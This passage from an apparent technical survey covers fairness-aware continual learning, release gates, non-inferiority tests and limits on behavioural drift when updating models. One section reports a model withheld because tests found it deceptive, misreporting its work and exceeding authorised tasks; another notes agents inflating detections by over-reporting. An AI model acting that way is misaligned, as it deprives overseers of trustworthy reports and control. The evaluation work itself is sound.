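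On the coloured digits, FaIRL's accuracy averaged over the training stages was between 75.7% and 90.4% with a random store, depending on how closely colour and digit matched. Park and colleagues got 41.1% under their own settings, which they blame on the instability of training the encoder and discriminator against each other. The small gaps they report for FaIRL are therefore little evidence in its favour, as with the weak X-ray models described earlier.

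### Updating without new labels

Lian and colleagues' method, MacFRL, is for developers who have correct answers for only the first task but know each person's group in every task. It holds several new datasets in a queue and estimates how much each differs from the data it has already used. It makes this estimate by training a network that can vary its depth, assuming that more different data need more layers. It then learns from the most similar dataset first, while keeping group membership out of its representations. It adds its confident predictions to the training data, so it has more to learn from when it reaches the most different dataset.

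The team tested MacFRL on six tables of personal data and two image sets, and reports that it beat competing methods on average in both accuracy and fairness. As a baseline for the accuracy figures, the last column of the next table shows roughly how accurate a model would be if it gave everyone the more common answer.

| Dataset | MacFRL | All tasks together, with labels | Same answer for everyone |
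|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 73.3% | 79.9% | 75% |
| KDD Census-Income | 72.2% | 94.4% | 94% |
| Bank marketing | 73.0% | 89.1% | 88% |
| Law School | 93.9% | 93.6% | 95% |
| Dutch census | 75.2% | 78.9% | 52% |
| Diabetes | 59.0% | 61.8% | 54% |

On the first four datasets, a model that gave everyone the more common answer would be more accurate than MacFRL and would perfectly satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds. That model would be useless because it could never identify the less common cases, so accuracy and these fairness measures are not enough to establish that MacFRL works on those datasets. Its results are more convincing on the Dutch census and diabetes data, where the two answers are about equally common.

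Changing the order also has a drawback for users. The data that differ most from the original are used last, so if they come from a badly served group, that group waits longest for an improvement.

### Groups too small to train on

All the methods that use group labels struggle when groups overlap. Ten skin tones, five age groups and two genders make 100 combinations, and some may have only a few examples. A large network can memorise those examples. Their training loss is then close to zero, so giving them more weight changes almost nothing.

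Checking one attribute at a time is easier than checking combinations of attributes, but it can miss gaps between the combined groups. Suppose a model is 90% accurate for young women and older men and 70% accurate for young men and older women. If the four groups are equally large, accuracy is 80% for women, men, younger people and older people alike. When there are several attributes, Lian and colleagues suggest measuring the gap for each one and reporting the largest, which would be zero in this example.

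A developer can also merge small groups, as Das and colleagues did when they reduced ten skin tones to three bands before combining them with gender. This gives each group more examples, but a band's overall result can hide poor results for one of its tones. Collecting more data from the small groups avoids this and makes testing more reliable. With only 30 test cases, for example, a model that gets 24 right has a measured accuracy of 80%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 65% to 95%.

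## Testing a candidate before release

None of the training methods above guarantees that a candidate will meet its limits on new cases, so the developer has to test it. An acceptance gate is a test, with thresholds fixed in advance, that a candidate must pass before it replaces the deployed model. Small test sets, repeated testing and badly framed statistical tests can let a harmful update through.

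### The steps of a gate

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, describe a release procedure that fits the limits set out earlier. With a test for improvement added, it has five steps:

1. Save an exact copy of the incumbent, then fix the cohorts, measures, tolerances and acceptable chance of error.
2. Train and compare candidates on development data, and choose one.
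3. Run the incumbent and the chosen candidate on the same held-out cases, which played no part in training or choosing.
4. Test whether the candidate improves enough on the new task and is non-inferior on every old task, safety measure and cohort. Non-inferior means worse by no more than the tolerance.
5. Release the candidate if it passes every test. Otherwise, keep the incumbent.

A developer can add limits on leakage and KL divergence, which the next section covers. If the candidate fails, the developer can repair it, but the repaired version needs fresh test cases.

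Zhang and colleagues keep the incumbent for everyone when any test fails. A developer could instead keep it only for the group whose test failed and give everyone else the candidate. That requires running two models and knowing each user's group at the time of use. It also needs stricter tests, because each group gets its own decision. If an update harms ten groups and each group's test has a 5% chance of missing the harm, the chance that at least one group gets the harmful candidate is about 40%. Cutting each test's chance of missing the harm to 0.5% lowers the overall chance to about 5%. Candidates often fail the tests for small groups because there are too few test cases, so those groups could be left with an outdated model even when the candidate would serve them better.

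### A candidate that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's own tests. It did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

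NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved in some ways, such as being less likely to give up when a task became hard. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it still fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. OpenAI did not let gains in one area offset a shortfall in another, which is the purpose of setting separate limits.

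Outsiders can't tell how strict the test was. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says Jain told the Wall Street Journal the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the newspaper's report did not name. These reports give no thresholds, scores or numbers of test cases. They don't show how large the decline was, or whether OpenAI had set its standard before seeing the results.

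### Why finding no harm is not enough

Suppose a candidate is 20 points less accurate than the incumbent for one cohort, and the tolerance is 5 points. The test set is so small that the measured difference has a standard error (its typical random error) of 10 points. Zhang and colleagues compare two rules for this case:

- **No detected harm:** release the candidate unless the data show with 95% confidence that the loss exceeds 5 points.
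- **Non-inferiority:** release the candidate only if the data show with 95% confidence that the loss is at most 5 points.

The no-detected-harm rule releases this harmful candidate 56% of the time, compared with 0.08% for the non-inferiority rule. Having less data makes the no-detected-harm rule easier to pass, because harm is harder to detect in noisy results. The rule therefore gives the weakest protection to small cohorts, which need it most.

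Requiring non-inferiority also causes many good candidates to fail. Zhang and colleagues tried their gate on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 3 points for each digit. In one experiment, further training on all ten digits raised average accuracy, but the gate rejected every proposed update. The test set had only 35 to 37 cases per digit. With 36 cases, their formula subtracts about 41 points from the measured change to allow for chance, so accuracy on each digit would have had to rise by about 38 points. The incumbent was already about 95% accurate, so no candidate could have passed. More precise formulas need fewer cases, but no real update in the study passed the gate.

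### Negative flips

Testing both models on the same cases shows which decisions changed as well as how accuracy changed. Suppose the incumbent is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and the candidate fixes 50 of the incumbent's errors but makes 40 new ones. Accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, but 4% of cases change from right to wrong. These negative flips can cause problems that average accuracy doesn't measure, because users and other software may rely on the old answers. A non-inferiority test for a cohort doesn't limit negative flips, since positive flips in the same cohort can offset them, so a developer who wants to limit them needs a separate threshold.

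Pairing the cases also makes the test more precise. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so the 910 cases that both models get right or both get wrong add nothing to it. The 95% lower limit on the change is a loss of 0.6 points. If the developer had tested each model on a different set of 1,000 cases and got the same two accuracies, the lower limit would be a loss of 1.2 points. With a tolerance of 1 point, the candidate would pass only the paired test.

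### How many cases a test needs

The simplest test for rare failures is to collect enough cases in a row without one. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of *n* cases in a row without a failure is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at *n* = 299. A developer who sees no failures in 299 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. With one failure, the same claim takes 473 cases. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 cases without a failure.

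The cases must come from the cohort that the claim is about. If that cohort makes up 2% of traffic, the developer needs about 299 / 0.02 = 14,950 logged cases to find 299 from it. Only those 299 need checking, provided the logs show who belongs to the cohort.

A model that meets the limit can still easily fail such a small test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, it has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 299 cases. Developers therefore need to consider both the chance that a good candidate passes (the test's power) and the chance that a bad one does.

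Showing non-inferiority usually takes many more cases. Suppose the two models are equally accurate for a cohort, but in 5% of cases one is right and the other wrong. The developer then needs about 4,300 labelled cases for a 90% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the new model loses at most 1 percentage point of accuracy. If the cohort makes up 2% of traffic, getting that many means logging about 214,000 cases. Few developers could do this for every cohort before every update, so most have to accept looser tolerances, combine cohorts or update less often.

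### Many tests and many candidates

If a developer tests 20 independent cohorts for harm, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, a harmless candidate has a 64% chance of triggering at least one. The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each alarm requires stronger evidence. But this correction makes harm easier to miss when a gate releases any candidate that triggers no alarm. Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate whose loss in one cohort was slightly over the tolerance. With 512 cases per cohort, a no-detected-harm gate released the candidate in 92.7% of trials with one cohort and 99.7% with 32. A non-inferiority gate released it in less than 3% of trials in both cases.

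The non-inferiority gate needs no correction for the number of cohorts. A candidate that harms a cohort can be released only if it passes that cohort's test, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many other tests there are. Extra tests do make it harder for good candidates to pass. A good candidate with a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests has only a 36% chance of passing them all.

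Testing several candidates requires a correction. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly too harmful. Allowing the release of any candidate that passed an ordinary 5% test led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. They apply a statistical framework called Learn then Test, which offers two corrections when the list of candidates is fixed in advance. The developer can divide the 5% error among the candidates, giving each of the 100 a 0.05% chance of passing wrongly, which reduced harmful releases to 3.0% of trials. Or the developer can test the candidates in a fixed order, each at 5%, and stop at the first failure. A harmful candidate can then be released only if the first harmful one in the order passes, so the total error stays at 5%.

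Seldonian methods choose a candidate on one part of the data and test its safety on another. If the candidate fails, they return no solution, and a deployed system keeps the incumbent. The safety guarantee can fail when the mix of users changes after the test, which is called demographic shift. Suppose a model's error rate is 2% for group A and 10% for group B. When B makes up 10% of users, the overall rate is 2.8%, which passes a 4% limit. If B grows to 40% of users, the rate rises to 5.2%, although the model hasn't changed. In an extension of Seldonian methods, the developer specifies a range of possible group shares, and the candidate must pass for every mix in that range. This assumes that cases within each group stay similar. Under the same assumption, separate limits for each group also hold when the mix changes, because they don't depend on the groups' shares.

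### Reusing the same test cases

A test set becomes less reliable each time a developer uses it to choose between candidates. Suppose 50 candidates are exactly as good as the incumbent, and each measured difference has an independent random error of about 1 point. The highest scorer will appear about 2.2 points better than the incumbent by luck, and will still appear so if the developer then judges it on the same cases.

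Feedback from a test set can also shape later candidates. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that answers every stored test case correctly and everything else wrongly. Developers rarely build such a model on purpose, but repeated tuning against the same cases moves candidates toward it.

Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, proposes a gate for developers who have only one set of labelled cases for both choosing and judging. It works as follows:

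1. Divide the labelled cases into three parts.
2. For each part, choose the best candidate using the other two parts, then compare it with the incumbent on the part left out.
3. Combine the three comparisons and draw 20,000 random resamples from the results, a technique called bootstrapping.
4. Accept the update if the gain exceeds 0.5 points in at least 95% of the resamples.
5. If it passes, choose the best candidate again using all the cases, and release that one.

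Sunaryono tested BRIDGE on five collections of tasks and checked each accepted update on separate data. Under a rule that accepted any measured gain, 12.5% to 25.6% of accepted updates brought no gain on the separate data. With BRIDGE, the share was 0% to 1.7%.

The next table shows how much each part of the gate contributed on 11 new datasets and on the 11 datasets with two possible answers in a collection of 14 from OpenML, a public data repository. The lower limit is the 95% condition in step 4, and the minimum gain is 0.5 points.

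| Rule for accepting an update | False improvements, new datasets | False improvements, OpenML datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Any measured gain | 19.1% | 27.7% |
| Separate cases for choosing and judging | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| Minimum gain | 10.2% | 16.7% |
| Lower limit | 7.0% | 13.7% |
| Lower limit and minimum gain | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| All three (BRIDGE) | 1.1% | 1.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from requiring a clear gain. Separating the cases adds little once the other two conditions are in place, and the difference it makes on the new datasets could be due to chance.

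BRIDGE also rejects many worthwhile updates. On the new datasets, accepting any update with a measured gain let through 59.5 updates with a real gain above 0.5 points per 100 decisions, while BRIDGE accepted 24.9. Reserving some cases for the final test kept false improvements almost as rare as BRIDGE did (1.3% or 3.2%, depending on how many cases were reserved), but accepted only 13.4 to 16.2 updates with a real gain of that size.

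In the clinical collection, BRIDGE accepted 1,199 updates with no false improvements. This result is weaker than it looks because the 12 tasks came from only six sources, and across those sources the advantage over accepting any gain could be due to chance (p = 0.17). The run also came after an earlier one that used a different measure on the same tasks and failed Sunaryono's own criterion.

A clinic may not want an update even if it improves the chosen measure. The accepted clinical updates found about 91 more true cases per 1,000 patients but also raised 197 more false alarms, so the number of patients flagged rose from 98 to 386 per 1,000. This counted as an improvement because the measure treated one true case as worth four false alarms.

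BRIDGE evaluates candidates on only one overall measure, so a developer would still need to test each cohort. The candidates were different decision thresholds and combinations of simple models for tabular data, not neural networks trained on new data, so BRIDGE's settings may not suit a language model.

### Gradual decline through acceptable updates

A gate can work correctly on every update and still allow a large decline, because ten updates that each lose a tolerated point add up to a ten-point loss. In drug trials, this is called bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the last one approved, the approved drugs can gradually get worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same problem in medical AI in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*.

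In one simulation, a developer proposed a series of updates to a diagnostic model. Each update had to improve either sensitivity (the true positive rate) or specificity (the share of healthy people the model correctly clears), and make the other no more than 5 points worse. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between the two, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each candidate only with the current version kept approving these updates, and both measures fell well below their starting values.

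Comparing each candidate only with the original model can let declines through once the models have improved, because the original is then too low a standard. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Comparing only with the original did about as badly as approving every candidate. Comparing with the current version gave the best average performance in this simulation, though it had failed in the first.

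Feng and colleagues propose two policies that handle both situations better. Both require a candidate to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. One also limits the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds to 0.2. The other gives the developer more room for error after proving that a version is better than the previous benchmark. This second policy suits products where occasional small losses are tolerable. Both policies controlled bio-creep in the first simulation and still approved useful updates.

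*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that these guarantees on errors hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. If patients or diseases change, a version that was better last year may be worse now.

### Validating an unlimited series of updates

Even with fresh test cases for every update, the chance of an eventual mistake grows with the number of updates. If each harmful candidate has a 1% chance of passing, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 will pass. Sun and colleagues' method, continual validation, keeps the total risk within a fixed limit by dividing that limit among all future updates.

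They apply it to AI agents that analyse data and decide whether an effect is real. The error they control is a false positive, such as declaring that a useless product feature works. The target is a false positive rate of at most 5%, and for each proposed update the method:

1. freezes the new version, including its code, prompts and settings;
2. generates new data for many scenarios in which there is no real effect, so every positive finding is an error;
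3. runs the new version and a trusted standard analysis on the same data;
4. calculates an upper limit on the new version's false positive rate in each scenario;
5. releases the version only if every upper limit is at most 4.52%, and otherwise keeps the current one.

The threshold is slightly below 5% to leave room for mistakes by the gate itself. The gate has at most a 0.5% chance of ever releasing a version above the threshold. Update *r* uses 0.24/*r*² percentage points of this risk, so the total stays below 0.4 points however many updates there are. The other 0.1 is reserved for errors in checking the standard analysis. Later updates get a smaller share of the risk and therefore need stronger evidence, but the number of simulated datasets required grows slowly. Since the data are new each time, a developer can't overfit to them.

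Sun and colleagues tested the method on two agents. One decided whether two drug products deliver the same amount of the active substance to the body, and the other decided whether to launch product features after A/B tests. In each run, a language model proposed one change per round for ten rounds, and the team did 20 runs for each method. The table shows the share of runs that released at least one version with a false positive rate above 5%.

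| Release method | Drug agent | Product agent |
|---|---|---|
| Release every update | 100% | 60% |
| Release if the agent detects more real effects | 100% | 95% |
| Reuse one fixed test set | 20% | 0% |
| Learn then Test | 0% | 0% |
| Continual validation | 0% | 0% |

The test for improvement did no better than releasing everything, because an agent can detect more real effects by reporting effects more often. In the worst run, the product agent's false positive rate reached 81.7%. The fixed test set worked for the product agent because the scenarios in it happened to cover every harmful change, but it missed some harmful changes for the drug agent.

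Learn then Test was safe but could evaluate only options listed in advance. It reached 52% of the best achievable power for the drug agent and 80% for the product agent. Continual validation could also evaluate new decision rules that the language model generated. It reached 82% for the drug agent and 96% for the product agent.

The guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios. For the drug agent, the false positive rate exceeded 5% in up to 24 of 690 other scenarios, reaching at most 5.8%. The experiments also tested only changes to settings and decision rules, not updates to a model's weights. The method could work for weight updates too, but the developer would need a reliable source of new cases with known answers. For refusals, this might be a program that writes new harmful requests, and the guarantee would cover only the kinds of request it writes.

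### Checking results as they arrive

Developers often want to watch a test and stop as soon as the answer is clear. With an ordinary test, each extra check increases the risk of being misled by chance. In one of Sun and colleagues' runs, the language model proposed checking a 14-day product test every day, but continual validation rejected the change, which would have raised the false positive rate to 17%.

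Anytime-valid tests let a developer check the results after each new case and stop at any point without invalidating them. After each case, the test gives an interval for the quantity being estimated, and there is at least a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains the true value. These intervals are wider than those of an ordinary test, so a developer who never looks early needs more cases to reach the same conclusion.

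*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses a non-inferiority test to compare a candidate with the incumbent on live traffic. The candidate can run in the background while users still see the incumbent's answers. When the models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so accuracy can't change by more than the share of cases on which they disagree. If the upper limit on disagreement is below the tolerance, the candidate is non-inferior and nobody has to label anything. Otherwise, people label a random sample of the disagreements.

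Balachandran's method saves a lot of labelling. Across 785 pairs of models, including small language models fine-tuned with LoRA to classify text, 56% of harmless updates passed without any labels. Where labels were necessary, the method typically needed 327, compared with 2,906 when people labelled all kinds of cases. But a small cohort's answers can change a lot even when overall disagreement is low. If the models disagree on 0.5% of all cases, and all the disagreements fall in a cohort that makes up 2% of traffic, a quarter of that cohort's answers have changed. The method can test each cohort separately, but it then needs stronger evidence for each.

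The guarantee also depends on people choosing which cases to label before they know whether the answers were wrong, so labelling cases because users complained would bias the result. The guarantee can fail when traffic changes, too. In tests, the intervals missed the true value in 6.4% of series with gradual change and 15.9% with sudden bursts, above the guaranteed limit of 5%. Using only recent cases reduced these figures to about 0% and 6.5%.

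Balachandran also divides the risk of error over an unlimited series of updates, much as continual validation does. This limits the chance of wrongly concluding that an update is within its tolerance. However, small losses that are each within tolerance can still add up, a problem called bio-creep, so the developer also needs to limit the total loss relative to a fixed earlier version.

The method works best when answers fall into a few categories. Two chatbots rarely give identical replies, so they would count as disagreeing on almost every prompt. Balachandran makes no claim about open-ended text, but a developer could still compare a simpler decision, such as whether each model refuses a request.

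## Bounding where and how far behaviour changes

Accuracy tests don't show where an updated model behaves differently from the deployed one. An update meant for medical questions might also change hundreds of legal answers, and if as many become right as become wrong, legal accuracy stays the same. Developers can limit such changes by declaring which inputs an update is for and counting the changes elsewhere. They can also keep the weights inside a region where old skills are guaranteed, or compare the two models on a fixed set of inputs and shrink the update if the models differ too much.

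### Declaring the scope in advance

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose that the developer commit, before training, to a "declared change envelope", a rule defining which inputs the update may affect. The developer publishes a hash of the rule, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. This keeps the developer from rewriting the scope after training to fit whatever changed. The scope must also be small to be meaningful, because no change could fall outside a scope that covered every input.

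The total share of decisions that change has two parts:

total change = (scope's share of traffic) × (change rate in scope) + (rest of traffic) × (leakage).

One of their updates trained Qwen2.5-7B to follow a company rule that files science and technology news under business. Its scope was sorting news by topic, which made up 8.9% of the test traffic. The update changed 23.7% of decisions in scope, or 0.089 × 23.7 = 2.1% of all decisions. A 2% limit on total change would therefore reject this update even if it changed nothing out of scope. It also changed 21.8% of decisions out of scope (the leakage). That brings the total to 2.1 + 0.911 × 21.8 = 22.0% of all decisions, so only about a tenth of the changed decisions were in scope.

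A developer can measure leakage without knowing the correct answers, by comparing the two models' decisions. Usama and Qadir use an anytime-valid test, so the developer can stop as soon as the evidence is clear. If no out-of-scope decision changes, it takes 451 cases to show with 95% confidence that leakage is below 2%. If the true leakage is 1%, it typically takes about 2,340. A test designed for a single tolerance, fixed in advance, needs only 172 cases in the first situation and 1,070 in the second.

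### How far ordinary updates leak

Usama and Qadir tested updates on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from 11 domains. Only about 7–36% of the decisions changed by the LoRA updates for medicine, law and the news rule were in scope. Ordinary accuracy tests would have missed many of the out-of-scope changes. For example, the medical update to Qwen changed 9.9% of out-of-scope decisions, and 7.7% switched between right and wrong, but accuracy outside the scope rose by 1.1 points.

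Some changes are numerical noise. Running the unchanged Qwen model with a different batch size (the number of questions processed together) changed 0.7% of its decisions because of rounding differences. Leakage from the medical update was 14 times as high.

The news rule leaked so much partly because the model had learned to switch to a particular option letter. In the training questions, technology was always option D and business was always option C. More than 80% of the out-of-scope changes were switches to C, including in questions unrelated to news. Shuffling the options during training reduced leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%.

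Leakage is hard to predict from a description of the update. A language model's judgments of whether each input fell within the scope were about as good as guessing at predicting which out-of-scope decisions would change. In most cases, a short trial update predicted these changes much better. But a developer who used those predictions to widen the scope until leakage fell to 5% would have to declare 19–40% of all traffic in scope.

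### Why leakage follows KL divergence

Across 256 updates, the ranking by leakage almost matched the ranking by KL divergence from the incumbent on out-of-scope inputs, with a correlation of 0.94. This makes sense, because a decision can change only if the probabilities move far enough. If *g* is the gap between the incumbent's two most probable options, Usama and Qadir prove that a change of decision requires

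D(*P*‖*Q*) ≥ *g*²/2.

Suppose the incumbent gives option A a probability of 0.60 and option B 0.30. The gap is 0.30, so the decision can't change unless the divergence on that question is at least 0.045. If the probabilities are 0.46 and 0.44, a divergence of 0.0002 may be enough. The medical and legal updates mostly changed close decisions like the second one, while the news rule also changed confident ones.

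A developer can use this result to screen candidate updates before a formal test, by measuring the share of out-of-scope inputs on which the divergence is large enough for behaviour to change. This share was below 10% on the developer's own data for 99 updates, and 93 of them leaked less than 5% in the test.

### Anchoring an update to the incumbent

Anchoring limits the divergence directly. It adds the distillation penalty described earlier, with strength *β*, but calculates it on unlabelled examples of the model's ordinary traffic, called anchor prompts, instead of inputs from the new task. The next table shows leakage with *β* = 1. The gain is the rise in accuracy for the medical and legal updates and, for the news rule, the rise in the share of technology articles filed under business.

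| Model and update | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, anchored | Gain in points, ordinary | Gain in points, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen, legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Qwen, news rule | 21.8% | 1.6% | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| Llama, medical | 15.9% | 5.2% | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Llama, legal | 15.6% | 3.1% | 8.8 | 11.7 |
| Llama, news rule | 30.5% | 2.7% | 83.1 | 83.9 |

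None of the six ordinary LoRA updates passed a test for 5% leakage. An anchored version of each passed after 200 to 1,750 unlabelled cases, although some needed *β* = 10. The team then retrained the anchored models and tested them on held-out questions, and all six passed again.

On a larger set of 6,277 medical questions, anchoring reduced Qwen's gain from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2. Other ways of reducing leakage lost more of the intended change. Scaling the news update down to a quarter of its size cut the intended change from 83 points to between 36 and 45 and still left several percent leakage. Penalising differences from the incumbent on the training prompts themselves could bring leakage low enough to pass, but only when the penalty was so strong that the model hardly learned the rule.

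How well anchoring works also depends on the training settings. With full fine-tuning at the highest learning rate tested, anchored updates still leaked 12–20%. At a tenth of that rate, with more anchors per step, they leaked 1.6–2.9%. Anchoring worked on a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, but no version of Mistral-7B passed the 5% test reliably.

Anchor prompts must have the same format as the behaviour they protect. Usama and Qadir used reinforcement learning to improve a small Qwen model's maths. The update caused only 3.4% unintended change on multiple-choice questions, but it changed the substance of 36.3% of short factual answers. Running the original model with a different batch size changed 5.9%. Multiple-choice anchors reduced the 36.3% only to 29.4%. Adding written questions and answers as anchors reduced it to 12.3% and kept the full gain in maths.

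### Where the method fails

Open-ended chat is too noisy for this kind of test. The team gave the models 2,000 ordinary chat prompts and had another language model judge whether the substance of each reply had changed.

| Model | Unchanged, different batch size | Ordinary updates | Anchored updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 21.4% | 40–45% | 23–29% |
| Llama | 11.4% | 45–51% | 28–40% |

No update passed the test even with 10% leakage allowed, and the unchanged model wouldn't have passed either. A small rounding difference can change one token early in a long reply, and then everything after it. The team also didn't check the judge against human ratings. Anchoring clearly reduced the number of changed replies, but this test can't certify that a chatbot's answers have stayed the same.

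Usama and Qadir's medical updates changed only 1.4–2.1% of refusal decisions on 720 unsafe prompts, compared with noise of 0.3–1.0%, and anchoring made no measurable difference. Seth and colleagues found that medical training had a much larger effect on refusals. Usama and Qadir trained the model only to choose the correct letter in 2,000 exam questions, which may change refusals less than training on full replies. Their result therefore doesn't justify skipping refusal tests after other kinds of medical training.

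### Keeping the weights in a certified region

The tests above examine a finished candidate. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead calculate a safe region before the update begins. This region, which they call a locally invariant domain, is a connected set of weight values that includes the current model. Every model in the region meets a fixed requirement, such as at least 90% accuracy on an old task. Any update that stays in the region therefore meets the requirement, whatever data or training algorithm the developer uses.

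In practice the region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. If the limits for a weight are 0.4 and 0.6 and training would raise it to 0.75, the method sets it to 0.6. This is easy to do after every training step, but it is hard to find a box that is safe and still leaves room to learn.

The method checks a box by calculating, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each unit could output. Suppose a model with one layer receives the inputs 1 and 3, and scores the correct class 3 and its rival 2. If each weight can move by up to 0.1, each score can move by up to 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.4. The worst-case scores are then 2.6 for the correct class and 2.4 for its rival, so the answer is correct everywhere in the box. If each weight can move by up to 0.15, the worst-case scores are 2.4 and 2.6, and the method has to count the answer as wrong.

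Doing this for every test case gives a minimum accuracy for the whole box. The calculation takes at most about four times as long as running the model normally. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then look for the largest box that meets the limit, using a primal-dual method like those described earlier.

The minimum also has to allow for chance, because the test cases are only a sample. With *N* cases and an acceptable error of *b*, the developer subtracts

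√[ln(1/*b*) / (2*N*)]

from the worst-case accuracy. With *b* = 5%, this is 1.2 points for 10,000 cases and 12.2 points for 100, so a guarantee for a small cohort would be much weaker. The cases must be a random sample that the developer did not use to choose the box.

### How useful the certified regions are

A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one, which may leave room only in weights that the next task doesn't need. In one test, a small network that had learned two handwritten digits had to learn two more inside its box, and its accuracy on the new digits was only 20%. Fixing the weights that mattered most to the old digits let the search widen the range of the others and raised accuracy to 39%. Accuracy reached 73% when the team used a few examples of the new digits to decide which weights needed room. The results varied widely between runs, but knowing something about the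 next update clearly helped.

In longer series of image tasks, the method's average accuracy was usually competitive with that of EWC and distillation, and the method also guaranteed a minimum accuracy. Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

The guarantees weaken as networks get larger. The calculation assumes that all the worst cases happen together, even when they can't, and the resulting error grows with each layer. In a deep network, a box that passes the check may therefore leave the early layers almost no room to change. For image classification with an 18-layer network, the team updated only the final part after the first task.

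They also tested the method on hate-speech detection and on sentiment analysis in several languages. Language models turned each text into a list of numbers, and a single layer classified it. The box covered only that layer, and the language models never changed. The method often matched EWC on the new data while guaranteeing much of the accuracy on the old data. These results support using the method to update a small classifier on top of a large model, but they don't show that anyone can certify an update to a whole chatbot.

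### Shrinking an update until it passes

A gate can also reduce the size of a finished update instead of only accepting or rejecting it. Hoy and Celik (2025) describe such a gate in *STABLE: Gated Continual Learning for Large Language Models*. It shares its name with the optimiser of Li, Coppola and colleagues but is a different method. For each LoRA update, the developer chooses one of three measurements on a set of anchor questions:

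- the fall in accuracy;
- the fall in the model's confidence in its own answers;
- the KL divergence between the models before and after the update.

If the result is over the limit, the gate searches for the largest fraction of the update that passes. If even a tenth of the update is over the limit, the gate rejects the whole update.

Hoy and Celik updated Qwen2.5-7B eight times in a row, each time teaching it the facts in one item, and repeated the sequence 12 times. Items from earlier updates became the anchor questions for later ones. The table shows the final model's improvement over the original on the eight items and its KL divergence from the original.

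| Gate | Limit per update | Average gain per item | Final KL divergence, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10 points | 4.1 points | 1.46 |
| Accuracy | 7 points | 5.0 points | 1.39 |
| Confidence | 0.08 bits per token | 2.7 points | 1.35 |
| Confidence | 0.06 bits per token | 1.8 points | 1.84 |
| KL divergence | 0.7 bits per token | 1.9 points | 1.56 |
| KL divergence | 0.5 bits per token | −2.5 points | 1.46 |

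The paper reports a 40% improvement for the best gate, but this is the sum of the gains on all eight items. The accuracies behind each average typically have standard errors of 5 to 10 points, so the differences between gates could be due to chance. The results also don't include a run without a gate, so they can't show that any gate reduced forgetting.

A stricter limit can be worse. The strictest KL gate rejected 17 of the 84 updates it checked, and the final model did worse on the eight items than the original model. Models with almost the same KL divergence also differed in accuracy. This is compatible with the 0.94 correlation that Usama and Qadir found, because KL divergence can predict how many decisions will change without showing whether the new decisions are better.

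### Checking the worst anchor

In the earlier example of 100 prompts, the average divergence was only 0.018, but the divergence on the one prompt that changed was 1.76. *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (Ariq and Shahid, 2026) proposes Certified Anchor-Based Adaptation (CABA), which applies its limit to the worst anchor because an average can hide a large change like this one.

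CABA holds back part of each batch of data from training and keeps those inputs as anchors for later updates. It then:

1. mixes the incumbent's and the candidate's weights in 20 proportions, from 5% to 100% candidate;
2. calculates the KL divergence between the incumbent and each mixture on every anchor;
3. releases the mixture with the largest share of the candidate for which no anchor exceeds the limit *ε*, or keeps the incumbent if every mixture fails.

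This guarantees a limit on the anchors only. To extend it to other inputs, Ariq and Shahid assume that every protected input lies within a distance *r* of some anchor, and that the divergence changes by at most *K* per unit of distance. The divergence on any protected input is then at most

*ε* + *K* × *r*.

If *ε* is 0.05, *K* is 2 and *r* is 0.1, the limit is 0.25, five times the limit on the anchors. Covering rare inputs can also take many anchors. If the protected inputs fall into 1,000 small regions and the rarest has 0.1% of the traffic, about 9,900 random anchors are enough for a 95% chance of at least one in every region. The developer could deliberately add rare, dangerous cases, but would have to know about them first.

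Ariq and Shahid tested CABA on a small model that recognises six activities, such as walking, from a phone's motion sensors. They updated one layer on data from five groups of people in turn and repeated the experiment three times.

| Method | Final average accuracy | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updates | 93.04% | 1.01 points |
| Replay | 93.17% | 0.85 points |
| CABA, *ε* = 0.05 | 88.48% | 0.00 points |
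| CABA, *ε* = 0.02 | 86.17% | 0.02 points |
| Frozen after the first group | 84.42% | 0.00 points |

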